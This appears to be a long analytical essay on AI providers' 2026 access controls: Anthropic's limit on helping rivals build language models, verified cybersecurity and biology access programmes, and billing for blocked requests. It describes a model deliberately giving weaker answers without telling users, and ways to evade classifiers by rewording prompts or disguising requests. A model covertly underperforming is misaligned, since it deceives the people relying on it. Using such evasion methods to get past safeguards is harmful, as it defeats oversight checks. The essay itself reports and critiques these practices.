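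The system card contains mixed evidence on how much Fable 5 would help a rival. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not doubled the pace of its progress. But when Anthropic tested how much the models could speed up a program that trains a small language model, Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast as the original on average, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. A researcher whose request goes to Opus 4.8 might therefore get less than half the speed-up. She could perhaps recover some of the loss by asking for further improvements, since Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements.

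Anthropic also sees the limit as some protection against Claude itself. A model with harmful aims could sabotage research at a company that relied on it, and Anthropic reasons that the limit gives other leading developers less incentive to use Fable 5 for such research. The hidden version of the limit suited this purpose poorly, because it made the model do worse work for those developers without telling them.

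Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could go on using its best model for frontier research while others could not. He proposed instead that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else has access (Fortune, 2026). Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a second company could use the model to build a better one. His rule would still slow the leader, which Anthropic's limit does not.

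Days before the launch, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic indicated that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. Limiting what others can do with Fable 5 is consistent with that position, and is also the form of slowing down that burdens Anthropic least.

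### The argument for silence

Suppose a rival company wants Fable 5's help with its training software. If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, an engineer can keep rewording the request to try to get it through. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated method that repeatedly alters a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. If the engineer instead gets a weakened answer with no notice, they first have to work out that it is weaker. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) cites the institute's method as a reason to think that hidden limits are harder to evade.

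Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew the hidden version, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

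This is why the change to visible limits came with a warning of more false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. The rival's request scores 95, and careful rewording can lower that to 80 without changing the content. If the engineer never learns about the flag, he has little reason to reword the request, and a threshold of 90 catches it. Once he can see the flags, the provider has to lower the threshold to 80 to catch the reworded version, which also flags every honest request that scores between 80 and 90.

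Haste probably added to the errors, since Anthropic had to replace the hidden version within days and says it put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. More work on the classifier should remove some of these false positives, but it will still need a wider margin as long as evaders can test it. Anthropic dropped its 0.03% estimate from the revised description of the limit and gave no new one, so outsiders can't tell how much the number of flags rose.

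Hiding the safeguards might not have stopped a determined rival. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, if hidden ones work better. Software for training models is also unusually easy to test, because its speed can be measured. A company could submit the same programming problem twice, once openly and once disguised as part of a weather simulation, and compare the results. A student with a single project would be much less likely to do this and would end up with slower code.

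One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to recognize the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another doubted that it would be so easy for someone who had never seen the model's full ability.

### The argument for telling users

Users can't report an error they don't know about. One commenter on the essay was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning preprint when the visible version of the limit switched them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told. This suggests that some false positives do little damage, but also that Anthropic would never have heard about this one under the original policy. The essay adds that complaints about earlier classifiers helped Anthropic make them more precise, and that a hidden limit could gradually grow without anyone outside the company being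 sure of it.

A second objection is that hidden limits make all of a model's answers harder to trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. He said he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field.

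By Anthropic's estimate, most suspicion of this kind would have been misplaced. If Fable 5 gives a poor answer to one request in 20 for ordinary reasons, 10,000 requests will produce about 500 ordinary failures and only three deliberately weakened answers. But a user can't tell which are which, and someone who works on training software every day is more likely to get a weakened answer.

The hidden limits do more damage when other people rely on the result. Some critics feared that they would keep academics from measuring Fable 5's abilities, since an evaluator who publishes a score has to know which model produced it. If a test included tasks about training language models, the limits could lower the score without leaving any sign in the answers.

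Customers can't tell whether a particular answer is the best the model can do. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the policy, expected it to affect very few customers and still meant Fable 5 to be helpful to them, but that wouldn't help a customer judge the answer. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov compares the arrangement to a fuel station that charges for premium and pumps regular for customers it considers the wrong kind. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic had announced the practice, though a notice on page 13 would hardly satisfy customers.

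Telling users seems the better choice, even with more false positives. A user who sees a notice can complain, use another company's model or accept the answer from Opus 4.8, which is still capable, while a user who isn't told may build months of research on a weakened answer. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert, writing as natolambert, says he lost more trust over the concealment than he would have over an open restriction. He can now test his own work with Fable 5 to find out where the limits are, which is what Anthropic feared rivals would do.

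Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

### Judging the work of competitors

Anthropic has less reason to correct the mistake when it blocks harmless work on language models than when it blocks a harmless biology question. Blocking the biology question annoys a customer and gains Anthropic nothing, but blocking the language model work may slow down a competitor. Anthropic also decides what counts as frontier development, builds the classifier and receives the complaints about it.

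Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. Neyshabur argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress, and gave the example of people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

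The limit is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive, because a company worried about safety and a company worried about market share would both withhold help from a rival with weak safeguards. They might differ over a rival with strong safeguards. If only safeguards mattered, a developer whose safeguards were at least as good as Anthropic's should be able to get full help. But *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the restricted category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and mentions no exception for competitors with good safeguards.

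Such an exception would have practical problems. Anthropic would have to inspect a competitor's safeguards, which the competitor might not allow, and it could not control what happened to the finished model. A company also doesn't need a safety reason to stop competitors from using its product against it. Many of the critics might have found a purely commercial ban easier to accept. Lambert, for example, complained that Anthropic described as safety what looked to him more like protecting its lead.

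The ban in the consumer terms is much broader than the limit in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the terms' list of competing uses includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this could cover a student's homework. Anthropic says its classifiers target frontier development narrowly and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The effect on researchers therefore depends heavily on which requests the classifiers flag in practice.

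### Three research projects near the line

The help page on Fable 5 and 5.1 now gives three examples of restricted tasks: distributed training infrastructure, the design of machine learning chips, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The examples don't include pretraining pipelines, which Anthropic still names in the system card, but a researcher can't conclude from this that Fable 5 will help build them, because the list isn't complete.

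Suppose a doctoral student wants to train a small language model to study how it stores facts. This is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and many people pursue it for safety reasons. She needs a program that reads text, feeds it to the model and saves copies of the model at different stages for her to examine. That program is a small pretraining pipeline. If she spreads the work over eight processors to finish sooner, she is also doing distributed training, at least in the literal sense.

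She is obviously not building a frontier model, but the classifier may not be able to tell. mkotlikov observes that training code carries no "scale tag", because the same patterns appear in large and small projects. The classifier could look for other signs, such as the number of processors in her settings or the amount of training text. A rival could evade this check by using Claude to develop its software on eight processors, then changing the setting to a much larger number without Claude's help.

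Next, the student wants a faster kernel so that she can run more experiments on her budget. Whether this request falls within the published scope depends on the hardware. The scope probably excludes a kernel for the graphics processors in most university laboratories, but it may include one for an unusual chip that a company has lent her. Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard" on the help page or explain why these chips matter. Perhaps it wants to avoid helping companies that design their own chips or can't buy the usual ones.

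A classifier can usually recognize the type of chip from the code, so this rule is easier to apply than one based on purpose. But it doesn't separate safety research from capability research, which aims to make models more capable, because the same kernel would speed up both the student's experiments and a commercial training run.

Finally, she writes an evaluation of dangerous behaviour that places a model in 1,000 simulated offices and counts how often the model hides a mistake from its manager. This requires no training infrastructure, chip design or kernels, so the limit on building language models should not affect it. Fable 5's other classifiers might still interrupt her if a scenario involves breaking into a computer, or if she asks the model to write out its full reasoning.

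Even this project can serve both kinds of research, just as a program that measures flattery can. A company could run her evaluation after every round of training and use the scores to make a more reliable product.

The published scope lists technical tasks instead of purposes, which makes it more predictable. But if the student's work on eight processors counts as restricted infrastructure, it isn't exempt just because she hopes to make models safer.

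### What has happened to safety researchers

Anthropic has tested whether its models refuse to help with safety research by giving them single coding requests with a clear safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model Anthropic had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. This is some evidence against the fear that Fable 5 would be useless for safety work.

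However, the test provides little evidence about the limit on building language models. Anthropic lists the changes it made to the system card when it replaced the hidden limits, and this test is not among them. The results therefore probably date from when the limits were hidden, and a weakened answer would not have counted as a refusal then. The test also used isolated requests with an obvious purpose, whereas much real research happens in long sessions where an AI agent reads and edits thousands of lines of code.

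Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. A reader of Lambert's second post reported being flagged for asking why a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had led to so little follow-up work. Answering that would hardly help anyone build a frontier model. But neither this reader nor the person checking the preprint describes a safety project, and two complaints aren't enough to establish how often such flags occur.

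Counts of blocked requests may miss some of the limits' effect, because researchers avoided the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations its writer had during the first day with many friends who do safety-motivated research. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limits, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. The notices should have reduced this fear, but another of Lambert's readers, who works on language models for genomes, wrote after the change that they would not even try Fable.

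Since June, Anthropic has kept the limit but told users more about it. The API now labels these refusals "frontier_llm", and Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger them. If a developer has enabled automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, a single mistaken refusal may lead the API to send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

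As of September 2026, Anthropic counted this classifier among those that make the fewest mistakes, and it charged for requests that the classifier blocked before any answer appeared. On its help page, Anthropic describes these as the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but its developer documentation refers to low "volumes" of false positives. Even a poor classifier could have a low volume of false positives, because few customers train language models. The student needs to know how often the classifier flags harmless work like hers, and Anthropic has published no figure for that.

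Anthropic also does not appear to offer safety researchers an exemption. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity, but none for building language models or studying their safety. The help page's plans for wider access also cover only biology and cyberdefence. A safety researcher whose work keeps triggering the classifier can send feedback, but Anthropic may not adjust the classifier in response.

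Lambert thinks Anthropic should have set up a programme from the start that gave outside researchers, including academics and people at nonprofits, access without these safeguards. In his view, keeping rivals out depends on knowing who the customers are. Checking who she is would be fairer to the student with eight processors than judging her by her code, which looks much like a rival's.

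## Verifying the user: access programmes for security and biology professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic already check who some of their cybersecurity and biology customers are. Professionals who pass get verified access, so the safeguards allow some requests that they would block from anyone else.

### What an identity check adds

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organizations joining the company's cybersecurity programme, suggests that new members test their access by asking the model for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, software that many websites use. If their access works, the model may write an exploit that runs only on their own machine. If it doesn't, the model may refuse and offer a program that checks for the flaw instead. The request is the same in both cases, but the response depends on a review that OpenAI carried out beforehand.

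Suppose 10,000 people want such an exploit and 100 of them are criminals. If 80% of the professionals but only 5% of the criminals can pass an identity check, 7,920 professionals and five criminals get access. In general:

odds of a criminal after the check = odds before × (share of criminals who pass / share of professionals who pass)

Here the odds fall from 1:99 to 1:1,584. If all 10,000 people typed the same words, no classifier could achieve this reduction from the text alone.

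The check also leaves 1,980 professionals and 95 criminals without access. Criminals make up 4.6% of this group, compared with 1% of the original one, so the provider has more reason to refuse people in it. That is hard on professionals who can't verify themselves for reasons outside their control, for example because OpenAI doesn't offer its programme in their region.

The five criminals who passed now have a less restricted model and may do more damage with it than before. An honest member may also turn dishonest later or have her account stolen. A passport shows a user's identity, but not whether a server's owner has agreed to let her attack it. Anthropic asks companies' in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. But this is a promise about future work, and the provider still can't see whether anyone approved the test behind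 a given request.

### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot with automated identity checks, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to The Machine Herald (2026), this was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work, and let members apply for higher levels of access if they proved more about themselves.

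Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defenders. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which protect the outside code that companies build into their software, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI wants further recipients to have a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so newcomers would probably struggle to qualify.

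Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the company divided it into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on systems and for controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some have Red as an exception.

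The tier also determines which models refuse less. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue members keep the standard safeguards unless their organization also has Red. Only Red relaxes the safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models. Red organizations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

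An independent researcher therefore can't normally get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, however thoroughly she proves her identity. She has to choose between OpenAI's best general model with standard safeguards and an older one with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue members.

To get Blue as an individual, she must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and turn on stricter account security. Since 1 October, she has also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for signing in. Nobody can copy the credential stored on it, so a thief who tricks her into revealing a password still can't get in. But if she loses all of her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently. If she stops meeting the security requirements, OpenAI can withdraw her access. She then has to verify her identity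 again and reapply, and approval isn't guaranteed.

Organizations fill in a form and go through a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then makes its own assessment, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. For Red, employees must sign in through the organization's central login system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the organization has registered.

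Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, employees who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch it on themselves. The extra setup is inconvenient, but it means that someone who steals a sales employee's account doesn't get the security team's permissions.

Verification makes the system more tolerant, but the provider still uses classifiers to judge each request. OpenAI may block or delay a verified customer's request, or reroute it to a fallback model, if it looks like offensive cyber work or is, in OpenAI's words, "too ambiguous to safely complete". The customer sees a message explaining that this reduces the risk of cyber abuse.

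Under OpenAI's general rules, which also apply outside Daybreak, an organization that keeps sending suspicious requests after a warning can lose its access. If the organization tags its users, OpenAI can block only the person responsible. At present, it may apply these individual blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI reserves them for violations of which it is highly confident, but says it cannot currently lift them, so someone blocked by mistake has no obvious way to regain access. It also asks the organization to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

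### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced access to Claude Mythos Preview for 11 partner organizations and over 40 others that build or maintain important software. The company later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

Other professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which started later in April. It was free, covered only Claude Opus and Sonnet, and had a single level of access. Cycode, a security company that joined, says Anthropic lifted blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited work such as writing ransomware. In an approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards for "the cyber use cases you described". Applicants' descriptions of their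 work therefore still mattered, although Anthropic reviewed the application first.

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers and opened Mythos to all of them:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Security teams, open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply.
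- Red Team Access adds authorized break-ins and exploit development. It is for organizations whose testers do this as their main work.
- Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight operating systems. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page with the current rules, also requires multi-factor authentication and requires API keys to be replaced at least every seven days, so that a stolen key stops working within a week. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

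Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or a redacted document from recent work. Anthropic also requires background checks. These rules make it harder to get access by inventing a company, but they also exclude a genuine firm founded six months ago by two experts with fewer credentials.

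In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system to make it unavailable), mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, along with any request that states malicious intent. It warns that members may also run into blocks on work their tier allows.

The system administrator with the vulnerable web server could apply for Defense Access, which covers validating a vulnerability. If she asks for an exploit to confirm that her patch works, the request is arguably both validation and exploit development, which belongs to Red Team Access. Even though Anthropic knows who she is, a classifier may still have to distinguish between the two.

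Membership normally covers only work on the organization's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval. Its staff must review everything before the client receives it, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI likewise restricts Daybreak to internal work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that a separate partner programme lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build Daybreak's capabilities into their products.

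Some applicants may fail for reasons unrelated to their honesty. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access. A security team may therefore get less access because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

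### Verified access for biologists

Biologists have had to wait longer. On 27 August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, researchers could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites applications but gives no criteria, waiting times or number of participants.

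The biology programme reduces the biology safeguards for researchers whose professional work Fable sends to a weaker model. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme does not help these researchers, because it relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers. When assessing institutions, it considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. These controls are useful evidence because a provider can check them, which it can't do with a scientist's intentions. But the vaccine researcher can't qualify if her university has no agreement with OpenAI, even if her laboratory has good controls.

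### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity access for individuals | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Access for organizations only | Daybreak Red; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team Access, up to 75 users; Specialized Access, up to 25 users |
| Models with relaxed safeguards for individuals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
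| What members still can't count on | Answers to requests that look offensive, abusive or too ambiguous | Help with prohibited activities or work outside their tier |
| Target for a decision | None published | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, currently longer; none for Specialized |
| After a failed application | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff can't override the result | New application after seven days |
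| Number of participants | Plan in April for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams; no current count published | Roughly 200 organizations in Glasswing; no count published for the wider programme |
| Approval rate | Not published | Not published |
| Life sciences | Select institutions with service agreements | Vetted researchers, by application |

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's broad programme with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations. The positions have since partly reversed for individuals. An independent researcher can now apply to Anthropic for its most capable cybersecurity model, while OpenAI reserves relaxed safeguards on its newest models for organizations. Neither company publishes how many legitimate requests it still blocks after approval, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's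 programme is more useful to independent researchers.

In October, Anthropic's target for every application was seven business days. The current targets are shorter for Defense Access but longer for Red Team Access. Some applicants had waited less than two days even in spring. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. A two-day wait is reasonable for someone planning next month's test but too long for a hospital that discovers an attack on Friday night and hasn't applied yet.

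To judge these programmes, outsiders would need to know how many rejected applicants later proved they qualified, and how many approved ones misused their access. An approval rate would not be enough. If a company approved 90% of applicants, the remaining 10% could be criminals, professionals with the wrong documents, or people who applied from the wrong account.

### Failed checks and inconsistent answers

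In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes trying to get access to OpenAI's tools for personal research. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. Persona's identity check succeeded, but OpenAI's page said that it could not verify the researcher's identity or that the account was ineligible.

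Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, although the page told the poster to retry. A teammate had got through after several attempts on different devices. The poster suspected a bug, perhaps triggered by first applying as an organization by mistake. This is one person's account, and OpenAI continued to look into the case privately. Still, an applicant who doesn't know why a check failed can't correct the mistake, whether it is hers or the company's.

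OpenAI has since admitted to a different error, a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, so members who had done nothing wrong lost their access. It apologized and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, again with no guarantee of approval. It has not said how many people this affected.

Some security researchers said that models behaved inconsistently even after verification, according to complaints that TechCrunch reported in July and Antipov (2026) summarizes in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*. The same request might get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal the next. Researchers then spent their time trying different wordings, just as they had before they were verified.

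Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained why blocking exploits also hinders defence. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice or depend on a rare setting, and it is hard to tell how dangerous the flaw is without trying to exploit it. A defender who can't test this may spend a week on a harmless flaw while a serious one goes unfixed.

Several teams had moved to open models they could run on their own computers. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM. Confidentiality was another reason besides refusals. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his colleagues preferred local systems for finding and exploiting flaws because the material then stays under the company's control. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so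 a company may not want to send it to OpenAI or Anthropic even with full access. Verification and the data retention that Anthropic normally requires of members add to this concern, because the provider then holds the company's secrets and knows whose they are.

Other researchers did not mind the filters much. They used AI to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools, and looked for the vulnerabilities themselves.

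### When the US government chose the customers

Anthropic was trying to admit more businesses to Mythos when the government's order of 12 June led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). For a short time, the company's own checks were not enough to give customers access.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 and that OpenAI had not named any of them. The same day, the government let some organizations return to Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the more restricted version, stayed offline. The government was apparently more comfortable letting known organizations use a dangerous model than letting the public use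 a restricted one.

This takes verified access about as far as it can go, and it drew objections from several sides. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection is strong, because a rejected customer could not know what to improve. The administration could reply that its review was meant to be temporary, and that it knew more than the companies did about foreign hackers and which infrastructure most needed protection.

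OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, to ordinary customers with standard safeguards. But the US government still takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, so a foreign power grid operator may need approval from both an American company and the US government to test its own defences with that tier.

### False credentials and resold access

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

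Resale defeats an identity check because the provider verifies the person who opens the account, who may have a genuine passport and job, while someone else types the requests. A verified account should fetch a higher price than an ordinary one because it can do more. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore prohibit members from passing on their access, and Anthropic limits the number of users in its two higher tiers, which leaves less room for strangers. Its rule that clients may never prompt the model serves the same purpose, since a security product with an open text box would give every buyer some of the seller's permissions.

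Anthropic tries to catch forged credentials by checking them at their source. It prefers links to public registries, certification directories or the issuer's own page, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These checks should stop someone who edits a certificate, but not someone who earned one honestly and later sells the account or uses it for crime.

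To catch such a person, the provider has to monitor what members do. Anthropic gives this as its reason for requiring data retention, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. But a criminal breaking into systems and a verified tester doing so with permission may leave very similar records. Monitoring is most likely to catch a resold account when the way it is used changes, for instance if a small firm in Leeds suddenly works through the night on systems in five countries. A real firm with a big new contract might look the same for a while, so the provider would do well to ask before cutting off access.

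Even perfect checks would not have stopped the attackers in the agency's warning who used open models, because anyone can download those models without being verified.

### Why defenders might deserve a head start

Anthropic argues that defenders should get Mythos first because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. If software owners search first, they can remove such flaws for everyone, leaving fewer for attackers who later get an equally good model.

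The head start that early access gives defenders can't last long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that the company expects many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months and that they might release them without safeguards. Defenders therefore benefit only from the flaws they can fix in that time. Suppose they find 1,000 flaws a month but fix 200. After six months, 4,800 known flaws would remain open, and an attacker who stole the list wouldn't have to search for them. Help Net Security notes that security teams already face a growing patching burden, so help with repairs may be worth as much as early access to the model.

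Which defenders get early access also matters. The makers of browsers and operating systems are a sensible first choice because each of their patches protects millions of people, but they can also afford large security teams. A volunteer who maintains web server software can't, and an attacker with a good model may find her code an easier target. OpenAI used this point in April to argue for broader access, noting that many organizations have no team on duty when someone discloses a flaw on a Friday night. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can now ask OpenAI for subsidized access through a form titled *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

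Broader access makes it more likely that an account ends up with a criminal. In the invented example above, a stricter check that only 1% of criminals and 40% of professionals could pass would admit one criminal instead of five, but about 4,000 fewer professionals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one criminal could do with the model and how many flaws those professionals would have fixed. The looser check is probably better for a model that only explains malware, and the stricter one for a model that writes exploits for power grids.

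The argument for a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can sometimes send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes far longer to test, make and distribute. If the design of a dangerous virus leaked from a verified biologist's account, defenders might not be able to respond in time. This is a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to admit biologists more slowly, but it also means vaccine researchers need a longer head start.

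A company that decides who counts as a defender can also favour companies it has ties to. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Security firms with early access can also offer customers something that competitors outside the programme can't. The partners' software is important enough to justify including them regardless of any ties. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

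## Charging users according to how their requests are classified

Anthropic charges the same price per token for Mythos as for Fable, so passing its identity checks doesn't change the price. But a classifier's label can change a user's bill, because Anthropic charges for some blocked requests and not for others.

### The rules for blocked requests

Anthropic changed these rules twice in 2026. Until 2 June, API customers paid for a refused request even if the model had written nothing. *Claude Platform* (2026), Anthropic's list of changes for developers, records that this ended a week before Fable 5 came out. At the launch, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) confirmed in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a request blocked before any output would cost nothing. Anthropic also didn't count such requests towards rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given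 time.

On 24 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company went back to charging for three categories. These were the rules in late November:

| Classifier that blocked the request | Block before any output | Block after the answer has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Charged | Charged |
| Distillation (extracting the model's reasoning) | Charged | Charged |
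| Building language models | Charged | Charged |
| Cybersecurity | Free | Charged |
| Other harms, or no named category | Free | Charged |

Blocked requests now count towards rate limits in every category, including the free ones. Anthropic warns that the list of charged categories may change. Its November documentation covers Fable 5.1 but doesn't mention Fable 5.2, though the rules presumably apply to it too.

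Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests in these three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and because it measures its lowest false positive rates there. Attackers also probe the cybersecurity classifier, so deterrence alone would be a reason to charge for its blocks. Because those blocks are free, security professionals don't pay when the classifier flags their harmless requests.

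This reasoning protects biologists less, because Anthropic doesn't count a block on dual-use research as a false positive. Suppose the biology classifier blocks 1,000 requests before any output. Of these, 50 are everyday questions it should have allowed, 900 come from researchers doing legitimate dual-use work, and 50 come from people who want to cause harm. By Anthropic's definition, 5% of the blocks are mistakes, but 95% of the charges go to people who meant no harm.

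These numbers are invented, and the real proportions are unknown. About three weeks before Anthropic began charging for biology blocks, Axios reported that the company had cut their number by 85%. That reduction mainly helped people with everyday questions, so professionals probably now make up a larger share of those who pay.

When a classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model has already written, though Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text. A security professional can therefore pay for a blocked request, depending on how quickly the classifier stops it.

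### What a mistaken block costs

If a fallback model answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately. A customer who sends a long document may therefore pay for two models to process it.

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a research paper in a 500-kilobyte PDF file at about 125,000 tokens. Suppose the vaccine researcher sends such a paper to Fable 5.2 and asks for a summary, which takes 2,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which costs $5 and $25 according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. At these prices, she would pay:

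| | Fable 5.2 answers | Blocked, under the June rules | Blocked, under the current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
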